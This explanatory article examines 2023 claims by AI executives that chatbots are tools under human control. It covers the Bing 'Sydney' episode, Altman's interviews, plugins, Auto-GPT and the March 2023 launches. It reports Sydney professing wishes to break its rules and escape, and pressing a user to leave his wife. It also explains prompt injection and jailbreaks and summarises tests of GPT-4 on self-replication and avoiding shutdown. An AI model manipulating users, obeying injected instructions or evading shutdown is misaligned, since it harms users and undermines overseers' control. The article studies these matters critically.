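# "A tool, not a creature": how AI developers assured the public of human control in 2023

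## What chatbots could do in early 2023, and what "tool" and "control" can mean

Artificial intelligence companies spent much of 2023 explaining their products to people who had never had reason to think about them. Journalists, senators and customers wanted to know whether chatbots were alive, whether they would take people's jobs and whether anyone could stop them. Executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft often answered that a chatbot is a tool and that humans control it. Whether that was true depends on which system and which people they meant.

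### How a chatbot answers

A chatbot in early 2023 was a language model that users interacted with through conversation. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict what comes next. The user types a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a page of broken code. The model calculates which words or pieces of words are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it predicts that the reply is over. It then does nothing until the user types again, when it works from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.

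OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a blog post of 16 February, explained how the company made ChatGPT. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to complete sentences from the internet, such as "instead of turning left, she turned ___", and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, some ability to reason and the biases in the text. In the second, fine-tuning, human reviewers rate sample replies according to the company's guidelines, and the company adjusts the model towards the replies they prefer. Reviewers cannot rate replies to every possible prompt, so the model has to generalise from the ones they did rate, and nobody at OpenAI had written down line by line what ChatGPT would do. The company compared the process to training a dog and conceded that the results sometimes fell short of its intentions.

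ChatGPT was useful but unreliable. When OpenAI (2022) launched it in November 2022, the company illustrated its improvement over a sibling model, InstructGPT, with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's answer pointed out that he died in 1506. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT could write plausible nonsense, could fail a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rewording, and usually guessed what an unclear request meant instead of asking for clarification.

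Apart from writing, these systems could do very little. The new version of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which had a chatbot built in, could look things up on the web. A Microsoft vice president demonstrated this in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, a 60 Minutes segment of March 2023, by asking whether an IKEA loveseat would fit in the back of a 2019 Honda Odyssey. But the chatbot could not buy the loveseat. In Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post from the middle of February, the company listed booking flights and sending email among the features that testers were still asking for. (Late in March, OpenAI's plugins and an independent developer's program, Auto-GPT, began to connect models to other software.)

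### Sydney

ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million people within about three months. Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Within days, some testers said the chatbot started arguments. O'Brien's Associated Press report *Is Bing too belligerent?* found that it might insult users' looks, threaten their reputations or compare them to Hitler.

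The best-known case involved Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, described two hours with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February. He first asked about its name and its rules, and it replied that it trusted the Bing team and did not want to change any rule. He then introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that a person represses, and urged the chatbot to describe its own, as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it wanted to break the rules, escape the chat box, be powerful and be alive. When he asked further questions, it wrote about hacking, then about a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, and a safety filter deleted the message. After about an hour, the chatbot said its name was Sydney, which had been Microsoft's code name during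 development, and that it loved Roose. It told him that he did not love his wife. When he tried changing the subject to garden rakes, it gave sensible advice about them and then wrote more about love.

The two answers about the rules are hard to reconcile with any settled wish. They fit rather well with a program that continues a conversation in the tone the user has set, which was Microsoft's explanation. The company said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the model could lose track of what it was answering, and that it sometimes took on the tone of the prompts, in a style the company "didn't intend". This explains the shadow self, but it explains the declarations of love less well, since Roose kept trying to change the subject. A model whose input includes its own earlier replies may well repeat itself, but that doesn't explain why it brought up love in the first place. Kevin Scott,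 Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why it had.

Scott also called the conversation something that would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) includes this remark among the two companies' efforts to reassure the public. The remark was too generous to Microsoft. Fortune (2023) reported on 24 February that a hostile Sydney had rattled users months before the launch, so Microsoft could have found at least some of the behaviour before then.

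On 17 February, soon after the story came out, Microsoft announced that it would limit Bing chats to 5 questions per session and each user to 50 questions a day (Reuters, *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*, 2023).

In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who claimed that its LaMDA model was sentient, and Roose had rolled his eyes at the claim. Sydney brought the question of machine consciousness to a much larger audience. The Times put the story on its front page, and Sydney's messages were emotional, written in the first person, and expressed a wish to be alive. Roose did not believe that Sydney was sentient. Neither did the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, who studies how AI affects the way people see themselves. In *The ChatGPT choice*, Eisikovits (2023) called chatbots sentence-completion applications, "nothing more, nothing less", and thought the more pressing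 problem was how easily people imagine a person behind the words. Sentence completion is a fair account of how the models work, but a weaker guide to what they can do. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University who had studied the technology since 2018, told CBS News that some behaviours had turned out better than researchers expected and some worse, and that nobody was quite sure how.

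In the same broadcast, Lesley Stahl asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whether the company had killed "her". Smith replied that he did not think she was ever alive. "It's a screen, it's not a person," he had said a moment earlier. When Stahl remarked that "this creature" seemed to have no guardrails, Smith adopted her word and said the creature had jumped them, "if you will", after two hours of prompting that Microsoft had not anticipated. Later in the interview he called Bing "a new tool". Stahl had raised two questions, whether Bing was alive and whether Microsoft controlled it. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a machine can also be out of control, as a car is when its brakes fail.

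### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. Fortune (2023) reported two days later that Microsoft had confirmed Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. The public had therefore used an early GPT-4, as Sydney, before learning that the model existed.

The reaction came from outside the companies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write safety rules that independent specialists could audit, while work on existing systems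 could continue. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed on 29 March along with hundreds of others, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

The signatories gave two reasons that bear on the word "tool". They described a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". A reader of Eisikovits would have disputed the word "minds". The complaint about prediction was stronger, because OpenAI had conceded much of it five weeks earlier with the comparison to a dog. The pause never happened. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable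 than people at nearly all intellectual work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

### Tool and agent

By 2023, people who worried about advanced AI had been arguing over the word "tool" for a decade. They used it for a system that informs a person or does a particular task on command, as opposed to an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without a new instruction for each. The contrast owes much to Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued in 2012 that "tool AI" would be much safer than agents (Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*).

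Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool then reports that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers could keep the calculation separate from the action in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected that they could do so in far more powerful systems too.

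A chatbot of February 2023 met half of this description. It produced text and left any action to the reader, but it did not show how it reached its answers. ChatGPT gave one fluent answer with no scores beside it, and its makers could not directly see why it had given that one. Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect a tool to manipulate its user, since it would have no goal that manipulation could serve. Yet Sydney, whatever the cause, sent Roose messages urging him to leave his wife. What worried Roose most afterwards was that text can do harm if somebody believes it, even when the chatbot has no power to act.

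Commenters on Karnofsky's post had raised related objections. One pointed out that driving directions are easy to check, whereas a person may approve a long and complicated plan without understanding it. Another, a systems administrator, described routinely writing a script to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later developed this point about drift from tool to agent at essay length. If they are right, a tool remains one only until someone finds it worthwhile to connect it to other systems. Their argument allows for calling ChatGPT a tool in its first months, but it is an objection to expecting its successors to remain tools.

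### Whose control

"Control" is a vaguer word than "tool" because it doesn't specify who has control. User control means the user decides when the system acts and what to do with its output. Developer control means the company that develops the system can predict, shape and limit what it does. Public control means laws and institutions decide what companies may build and how people may use it.

A person can have one of these kinds of control without the others. Speaking to CBS News, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an institute for ethical AI, compared chatbots with medicines. She said drug companies have to run trials and disclose side effects, but much of the technology industry does not. Suppose someone buys an untested herbal sleeping remedy online. The buyer decides whether to swallow it, how much to take and when to stop. The seller does not know what it will do to a given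 body, and no agency has checked. The buyer has user control and almost nothing of the other two, and even the user control is less useful than it seems, because the buyer cannot tell what they are choosing.

Roose was in roughly that position. He could, as he noted, have closed the browser window at any moment. Microsoft's control was partial. It had failed to predict the chatbot's behaviour and could not explain it, but it was able to limit it almost at once. Smith offered the speed of the repair as reassurance, asking CBS News how many problems in life are "fixable in less than a day". The speed is fair evidence that Microsoft could limit the behaviour, but not that it could predict it. The repair worked partly by shortening every conversation, including harmless ones, and Stahl, who tried Bing before and after, found it was no longer fun. As for public control, no American agency had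 to approve a chatbot before its release. Smith expected laws to come and said he would probably support a regulator for digital technology, a subject Altman would raise in the Senate in May.

All three kinds of control appear in OpenAI's February post. The company wanted AI to be a useful tool that each user could customise "up to limits defined by society", described its imperfect methods of shaping the model, and promised to seek public input on the limits. Such input gives the public much less than control, because the company still chooses whom to ask and whether to follow the advice.

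### Description, advice and forecast

The meaning of "AI is a tool" also depends on how a speaker uses it. It may describe an existing system, in which case anyone can check it against what the system does. As a description of ChatGPT in its first months, it was mostly accurate, at least in that people rather than the chatbot took the actions.

Calling a chatbot a tool may be advice on how to think about it. When Smith told Stahl that people need to recognise when they are talking to a machine, he was recommending an attitude, which can be judged by whether people who adopt it are better off. The advice has limits even for a well-informed user. Roose knew that the models predict words and had tested half a dozen of them, but he still had trouble sleeping after his evening with Sydney.

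Or it may be a forecast, as it was for Karnofsky, who thought tool mode should be the default picture of AI systems more intelligent than people. Facts about a chatbot in 2023 can do little to confirm that forecast, because it depends on what companies later decide to build and sell.

A company can also use "tool" for what it is trying to make, and readers can easily mistake that goal for a description. OpenAI wrote that it intended fine-tuning to produce "a safe and useful tool", and in the same sentence that the process sometimes fell short. An executive who later said simply that ChatGPT was a tool gave a firmer assurance than the company had given in writing.

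## Sam Altman's interviews: "a tool that is very much in human control"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that firmer assurance to Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News on 15 March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. He repeated it, or a close variant, on a podcast later that month, in the Senate in May and in interviews over the next two years.

### The interview with ABC News

According to Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), Altman told Jarvis that people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of its product. He was worried about large-scale disinformation and, now that the models were getting better at writing code, about cyberattacks.

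Altman did reject what ABC described as the science-fiction fear of AI models that don't need humans, make their own decisions and plot world domination. He said GPT-4 "waits for someone to give it an input" and added, "This is a tool that is very much in human control."

The account of the fear is ABC's and only the reply is Altman's, so his argument needs a little reconstruction:

1. GPT-4 does nothing until someone gives it an input.
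2. If a system does nothing until someone gives it an input, humans control it.
3. So humans control GPT-4.

Altman stated the first and third lines and left out the second, as people usually do in conversation. The first line was true of ChatGPT that week. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same two stages of training that OpenAI had explained in February, and neither stage gives the program a way to start itself.

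The problem is in the second line. A system that waits for input gives its user control over when it runs, but it doesn't follow that anyone controls what it does once it is running. Sydney, the Bing chatbot that told Kevin Roose to leave his wife, waited for him to type before sending each message, and Microsoft neither intended those messages nor could explain them.

Altman said that humans were in control of AI, but that he was afraid of who those humans might be. He said other developers would release systems without some of OpenAI's safety limits, and that society had limited time to work out how to regulate them. The interview also covered Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever led in AI would probably rule the world, which Altman called chilling. He hoped that AI would instead become "an amplifier of human will".

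An amplifier works equally well for good and bad intentions, so this second fear fits the argument. Bad people can misuse a system only if it does more or less what they ask. But safety limits also give control to the people who set them, because the limits exist to stop users from getting what they ask for. Altman told ABC that ChatGPT would not explain how to make a bomb because of measures OpenAI had built into it. In that case there are humans on both sides, the user and the people at OpenAI who set the limits, and we can't tell from the phrase "human control" which of them should win or which will.

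### The Fridman podcast

Lex Fridman, a podcaster who has worked in AI research, released a roughly two-and-a-half-hour conversation with Altman on 25 March. They probably recorded it around 20 March, since Altman said Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed only ten days earlier.

The passage about creatures comes near the end and grew out of a remark about pronouns. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said he had never felt any pronoun other than "it" towards OpenAI's systems and wondered why most other people did. Fridman said that he himself anthropomorphised aggressively. Altman then said it was really important to educate people "that this is a tool and not a creature". (The shorter version, "a tool, not a creature", is the one he used in the Senate in May.)

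Fridman partly agreed, but he expected society to have room for creatures as well and wanted hard lines between them and tools. Altman was happy for people to call something a creature if it was one, but thought it "dangerous to project creatureness onto a tool". Fridman suggested that doing so openly might make a tool more usable. Altman conceded that some interface features might work that way, but he still wanted to be careful.

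Fridman worried that the more a system resembles a creature, the more it can manipulate people emotionally, while Altman worried that people would rely on it for things it could not do. Both concerns are about users' beliefs and feelings, not whether OpenAI could control GPT-4. In this passage, Altman assumed without argument that GPT-4 was a tool and recommended that people think of it that way.

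Altman had been much less reassuring earlier in the same conversation, when Fridman asked how to solve the problem of alignment, that is, how to make an AI system act as its makers or users intend. He said he wanted to be "very clear" that he did not think we had yet "discovered a way to align a super powerful system". OpenAI did have a method that worked at the current scale, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was the fine-tuning with human reviewers that the company had described in February. But he said even this might not be mainly an alignment method, because much of its value lay in making the system easier to use. New Atlas' *Sam Altman asks* reported the admission the next day.

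Fridman also put to him the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone because keeping it aligned is almost impossible. Altman said there was "some chance of that" and that people would not work hard enough on the problem unless they treated it as real. (He would write about superintelligence, with two colleagues, in May.)

A person can consistently believe that GPT-4 is a tool in human control and that nobody knows how to align something far more powerful. But stating both beliefs gives a much narrower reassurance than stating only the first, and ABC's written account includes nothing like the second. A viewer who came away thinking that AI was under control had heard a claim only about GPT-4, made in the week of its release.

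### From GPT-4 to "what we're building"

In June, Altman spoke to David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, for the magazine's radio programme. In the interview, also released as *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Altman described GPT-4 modestly, as software that performs "complicated statistics" on whatever a user types and replies with more text. Like his statement to ABC, this was a claim that anyone who understood how the model worked could have checked.

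Altman then went further: "I don't believe we're on a path to build a creature." This is a forecast, like Karnofsky's, though Altman phrased it as a belief. It concerns systems that did not exist in June 2023, and nothing about GPT-4 could have confirmed it.

The forecast is also hard to score, because Altman did not say what would count as a creature. If he meant a conscious being, there is no agreed test for that. On Fridman's podcast, he had said he thought GPT-4 was not conscious, and he had described a test suggested by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. A model would be trained on data carefully stripped of every mention of consciousness and subjective experience, then given a description of the experience to see whether it recognised it at once. Altman said a positive result would shift his view somewhat. Such data would be very hard to assemble, because people write so much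 about their own experience.

If Altman instead meant something that acts on its own initiative, people can check his forecast against the products that companies later sell, and the answer is a matter of degree.

Altman repeated the contrast between a tool and a creature in early 2024 to The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Sees AI As A Powerful Tool* reported that he thought the idea of AI as a creature was a misconception from science fiction. He said the creature made "a better movie plot", but anyone who used ChatGPT could see that it was "clearly a tool". He added that tools also carry risks, though different ones.

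In *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Is Building AI "Creatures"*, Christian found that a close reading of this answer made it harder to say what it covers. Altman first called ChatGPT a tool outright. A few sentences later he said that "what we're building" was like a tool, which includes products nobody outside the company had seen. He never quite said that AI in general was a tool. Christian thought the claim was probably fair in a strict sense for the systems of the time, but he found it hard to say whether the AI agents then being discussed, which would act with some autonomy, would be tools or creatures.

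Using ChatGPT gives people good evidence of how much control they have over it, but little evidence of how well its makers understand it. Similarly, a driver learns very little from driving a car about whether the factory can explain why the brakes sometimes fail.

In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Altman whether AI systems were alive. Altman said they were not. They did nothing unless somebody asked, he said, and had no sense of agency or autonomy. This was the argument of March 2023 almost unchanged, but OpenAI's products had changed a good deal. In January 2025 the company had released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms, place orders and book appointments. Operator also did nothing until somebody asked. So the premise was still true, and it was worth less, because a single request could now set off a long series of actions where it had once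 produced a paragraph of text. (A month later Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, took the opposite view and called the systems creatures.)

In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October, Altman discussed why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. The earlier argument had not covered this worry, since a chatbot that responds only when prompted can still persuade millions of people of something nobody intended them to believe.

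### Who gives the input?

Two developments within about two weeks of the ABC interview showed why "someone" was the weak word in Altman's claim that the tool "waits for someone to give it an input".

On 23 March, after Altman had apparently recorded the Fridman podcast but before it came out, OpenAI announced plugins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that a language model by itself can only emit text. The text may contain useful instructions, but to follow them "you need another process". Plugins supplied that process. A company such as Expedia or OpenTable writes a description of its service and the commands it accepts. If the user has enabled that plugin, ChatGPT's software adds the description to the prompt. The model, still just predicting text, can then write a command in the right form. The software sends the command to the company's computers and adds the answer to the conversation,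 and the model continues from there. In February, Bing's chatbot could work out whether a loveseat would fit in a car but could not buy it. With a suitable plugin, buying it was a small further step.

OpenAI kept people fairly closely involved in these actions. Plugins were to act on a user's explicit request, and only in "safe, constrained" ways. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code-writing plugin ran in a sealed environment without internet access.

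OpenAI also warned that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions, and that a model's mistaken or misaligned actions might now do damage in areas that a chatbot could not reach. Its testers found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails and carry out prompt injection. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a text that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as though the user had written them. The model has still waited for someone to give it an input, but that person is a stranger to the user.

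A week later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Scotland, released Auto-GPT. The user types in a goal. Auto-GPT sends the goal to GPT-4 with a list of commands it can carry out, such as searching the web or saving a file, and asks for the next step. GPT-4 replies with text that names a command. Auto-GPT runs the command, adds the result to its record of the job, and sends that back to GPT-4, so the results of each step inform the next, as IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* explains. The cycle repeats until the model's reply indicates that the job is finished or the user stops it. According to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*, a single request could do work that took several prompts in ChatGPT.

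GPT-4 is the same model whether a person or Auto-GPT is using it. It receives text, returns text and stops. Every call from Auto-GPT fits Altman's description, except that ordinary software does the job of the person at the keyboard.

Fanatical Futurist's *Devs used hacks to create AutoGPT* (2023) reported that Richards's program still asked the user's permission before each step. But it also had a "continuous mode" that skipped the question. *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the project's warning that the mode was not recommended and might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Users could stop it by pressing Ctrl and C.

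### One goal, fifty actions

A café owner might give a program of this kind a single goal, to find a cheaper supplier of paper cups and order a trial box. If the program runs in continuous mode and works well, and the owner has given it a browser, an email account and a payment card, it might take 50 actions: 12 web searches, 20 visits to suppliers' pages, 8 enquiries sent, 8 replies read, one price comparison and one order.

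The model has received about fifty inputs and has waited for each one. The owner wrote one of them, and the program assembled the rest from the owner's goal, the model's earlier replies, and text from strangers' websites and emails.

If the owner had done the same job by chatting, they would have read each reply before typing the next message, with dozens of chances to notice, say, that the model had mistaken a price per hundred cups for a price per thousand. In the loop, the mistake goes into the comparison and then into the order.

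Small error rates also matter more in a long run. If each action has a 98% chance of going right, the chances are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the chance that all fifty actions go right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With a 99% chance per action, it is about 60%. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, so these figures are too low as predictions, but they show why someone who has found a chatbot's single answers reliable may be badly surprised by how often a run of fifty actions goes wrong.

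The owner still has some control. They chose the goal, handed over the card and could have stopped the program at any point if they were watching. They would have kept much more control if the program had asked for approval at every step, but they would have had to click "yes" fifty times, mostly on requests too dull to read. As the systems administrator who replied to Karnofsky in 2012 had described, people tend to remove the approval step once the answers look reliable.

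In the spring of 2023, Auto-GPT would probably have failed to get the café its cups. It often got stuck repeating a subtask because it had lost track of what it had already done, and each step required a paid call to OpenAI. When a reporter asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. Someone else set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude remarks about people on Twitter. These cases support both halves of what Altman told ABC, since the system was bad at pursuing a goal on its own and the harmful goal came from a human.

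### What the testers found

OpenAI had better evidence that GPT-4 would not escape human control than the argument that it waits for input. The GPT-4 system card, a safety document released with the model on 14 March, describes how OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The centre tested whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help. The tasks included a phishing attack, which tricks someone into giving away information such as a password. In these preliminary tests, GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating itself, gathering resources and avoiding being shut down.

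This is the kind of evidence Altman's conclusion needed, because the testers tried to make the model act independently and it could not do it well. But they could not fine-tune the model for the tasks, as a determined person with the right access might. They also did not have the final version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to what had held the earlier versions back. Still, the company's decision to order the tests suggests that it did not think waiting for an input was enough to keep a system under control.

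The result applies to GPT-4 and not to its successors. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast. METR measures a task by how long it takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and the November update added tasks that take people far longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against applying such figures to all intellectual work, since the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America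 reported that when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

### What OpenAI could control

Altman's argument that ChatGPT waits for input does show that users had real and useful control over the March 2023 version. A person started every exchange, read the reply and decided what to do about it. Altman's answers to Fridman are more informative than anything he told ABC about how far OpenAI could predict, shape and limit the model.

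Altman was proud that OpenAI could forecast how capable a model would be before it had finished training it. That forecast covers the model's general ability, not what it will write to a particular person. On whether OpenAI understood why the model did one thing and not another, Altman said, "Certainly not," and then, "Not always." He also said that each time the company released a model, the outside world discovered abilities and weaknesses that OpenAI could never have found internally. He meant this as a reason to release early, while the stakes were low. It is a reasonable argument, but in making it he also admitted that much of the model's behaviour would surprise its makers.

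OpenAI could shape the model's behavior only imperfectly, because users kept finding "jailbreaks", wordings that got the model to ignore its rules. Altman thought people would need them less once OpenAI worked out how to give users more control within broad bounds. Until then, each successful jailbreak gave a user more control by taking some away from OpenAI. Made-up facts were worse, because users hadn't asked for them and OpenAI didn't want to supply them. The model produced them only in response to an input, but the person giving the input didn't control whether the answer was true. Altman told ABC that this "hallucinations problem" was what he tried to caution people about most.

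OpenAI's strongest claim to control was that it could cut off access to its models. When Fridman asked about an off switch, Altman joked that he kept it in his backpack, then said OpenAI could take a model off the internet or turn off the connection that let other people's software use it. This applied to agents too. Auto-GPT ran on GPT-4 through a paid OpenAI account, so OpenAI could have cut off any user. That is a better reason for calling GPT-4 controllable than the one Altman gave ABC, but it holds only while the model stays on computers that OpenAI controls. Altman told Fridman that there would certainly soon be many capable open-source models with few or no safety controls. The developer of such a model can't shut it down once people have downloaded it.

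Altman told Fridman that the tool would cause harm as well as bring tremendous benefits. He said that tools could not have responsibility in the sense he understood, and that OpenAI was responsible for the ones it put out. At least on this occasion, he did not use the word "tool" to pass the blame to users.

Outsiders could do little to check how well the company was carrying that responsibility. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data, computing power and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. It said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more details with some third parties. In the meantime, people who wanted to know whether GPT-4 was "very much in human control" had to rely on the company's account, the results of tests it had arranged, and their own use of the model.

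## Four product launches in March 2023

Altman's interview with ABC fell in an unusually busy week. Between 14 and 21 March 2023, four companies launched or announced products built on language models, and each published a post explaining its product. The posts had room for both promises and warnings, unlike Altman's one-sentence assurance on television.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March (Guzman's *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, 2023). Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, announced its own model the same day in *Introducing Claude* (2023). It had been testing Claude with partners such as Quora and Notion and now offered it more widely. On 16 March Microsoft (2023) announced 365 Copilot, which puts GPT-4 and other language models inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Only 20 customers were testing it at the time, according to a companion post (Microsoft, 2023). On 21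 March Google began opening its chatbot, Bard, to people in the US and UK, which two of its vice presidents announced in *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023).

All four products ran on programs that predict text, but the companies described them quite differently.

| Product | What the company called it | What the user decides | What the company could not guarantee | Language that suits a person |
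|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A "model" that might become a "valuable tool" | Its style and task, "within bounds" | Correct facts, sound reasoning, or limits that always hold | Very little; it can be "gullible" |
| Claude | An "AI assistant" | Its personality, tone and behaviour | Nothing specific | A human name; "honest" |
| 365 Copilot | A "copilot", and a "productivity tool" | What to "keep, modify or discard" | That a draft is right | "Works alongside you"; a "storytelling partner" |
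| Bard | An "early experiment" | Which draft to start from | Accuracy or freedom from bias | It made Google's staff laugh and wrote the sign-off |

### Four nouns

At the very end of its launch post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI looked forward to the model "becoming a valuable tool in improving people's lives". In the ABC interview later that week, Altman said it already was one.

In the rest of the post, OpenAI openly wrote that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable", because it makes up facts and reasons badly at times, and that customers should take great care with its output, for example by having a person review it or by avoiding high-stakes uses altogether. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content, but a determined user could still get some. In his Twitter announcement, quoted in AIwire's *GPT-4 Has Arrived* (2023), Altman called the model "still flawed,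 still limited" and said it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it.

Anthropic made the firmest claim of the four, that Claude had "a high degree of reliability and predictability". It gave no figure for either and named no particular failing. Most of the post consists of praise from customers. The head of Robin AI, a company that uses Claude to suggest wording for contracts, called Claude "very confident at drafting". Confidence is a doubtful merit in drafting contracts, since OpenAI warned on the same day that GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong", and nothing suggests that Claude was immune. Anthropic plainly knew about the problem, because its post of 30 March about using Claude in the messaging program Slack mentioned both hallucinations and Claude's mistakes about its own abilities, according to Plushcap (2023), which summarises company blogs.

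"Assistant" and "copilot" are job titles that imply the user is in charge, which is presumably why companies like them. Altman had also used the word "co-pilot" with ABC. But an airliner's copilot is a qualified pilot whose job includes noticing the captain's mistakes, whereas Microsoft was asking its customers to catch Copilot's mistakes.

Google promised the least by calling Bard an "experiment." It also made the public part of the test, since Hsiao and Collins wrote that the next critical step in improving Bard was feedback from more people. They called a language model a "prediction engine" and gave an example of a mistake. When asked for easy indoor plants, Bard had given the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*.

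Their post is also the most playful about Bard as a character. It ends with "Until next time, Bard out!", a line that Bard had suggested. When the CBS programme 60 Minutes later asked Bard why it helps people, Bard replied, "because it makes me happy." James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained to the presenter, Scott Pelley, that the model had learned such language from books and novels written by people, and that "there's nobody there".

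### Keep, modify or discard

Of the four, only Microsoft used the word "control" in a promise to the user: "With Copilot, you're always in control. You decide what to keep, modify or discard."

The promise depends on how Copilot works. A user types a request, such as "draft a two-page project proposal", and names a document and a spreadsheet to draw on. Copilot collects the relevant material from the customer's files, emails, chats and calendar and passes it to a language model, which writes a draft. The user sees the draft on screen and can edit it, ask for another version, send it or delete it. This keeps the user in control because nobody else sees the proposal until the user decides to send it.

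Reviewing a draft before using it can give a person real control. Suppose a manager asks Copilot to write an email turning down a supplier's offer. The manager knows what the email should say, so they will notice a wrong price or a rude sentence, and discarding the draft takes a minute. People have long worked this way with secretaries and speechwriters.

Another of Microsoft's examples, "Summarize what I missed in the meeting," is much harder to review because the user was not there. If the summary says that everyone agreed on a date when the finance director had objected, the user will see nothing odd. Microsoft said that Copilot links to its sources. Links make it easy to check a claim that looks doubtful, but they are little help with an omission, because there is nothing to click. The user could go through the whole record of the meeting, but then the summary would have saved no time.

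That difficulty applies to most of what Microsoft was selling. It promised that Copilot would help people clear their inboxes "in minutes, not hours", but a person who does that has not read the emails. Users save less time the more carefully they review Copilot's work.

Google's Bard let users choose among several drafts, which has a similar weakness. Users can pick the wording they like best, but someone who doesn't know the scientific name of the ZZ plant is no better able to spot the mistake after reading three versions of the list.

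Microsoft's evidence that Copilot would help came from a different product. In a 2022 survey by GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, 88% of developers who used its coding assistant reported being more productive. The survey measured how productive developers felt, which may differ from how much they produced. Programmers can also run their code to see whether it fails, but there is no such test for a project proposal.

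### When review becomes routine approval

Microsoft also made a stronger promise than the one about control. It wrote that Copilot would sometimes be right and sometimes "usefully wrong", "but it will always put you further ahead." An experiment that year found a case in which GPT-4 did not put its users further ahead.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it. About half the consultants did 18 tasks that suited the model, such as inventing a new shoe and planning how to market it. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated far higher.

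The other half had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed the problem so that the spreadsheet appeared to settle it, but a careful reading of the notes led to a different answer. GPT-4 tended to miss this. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training.

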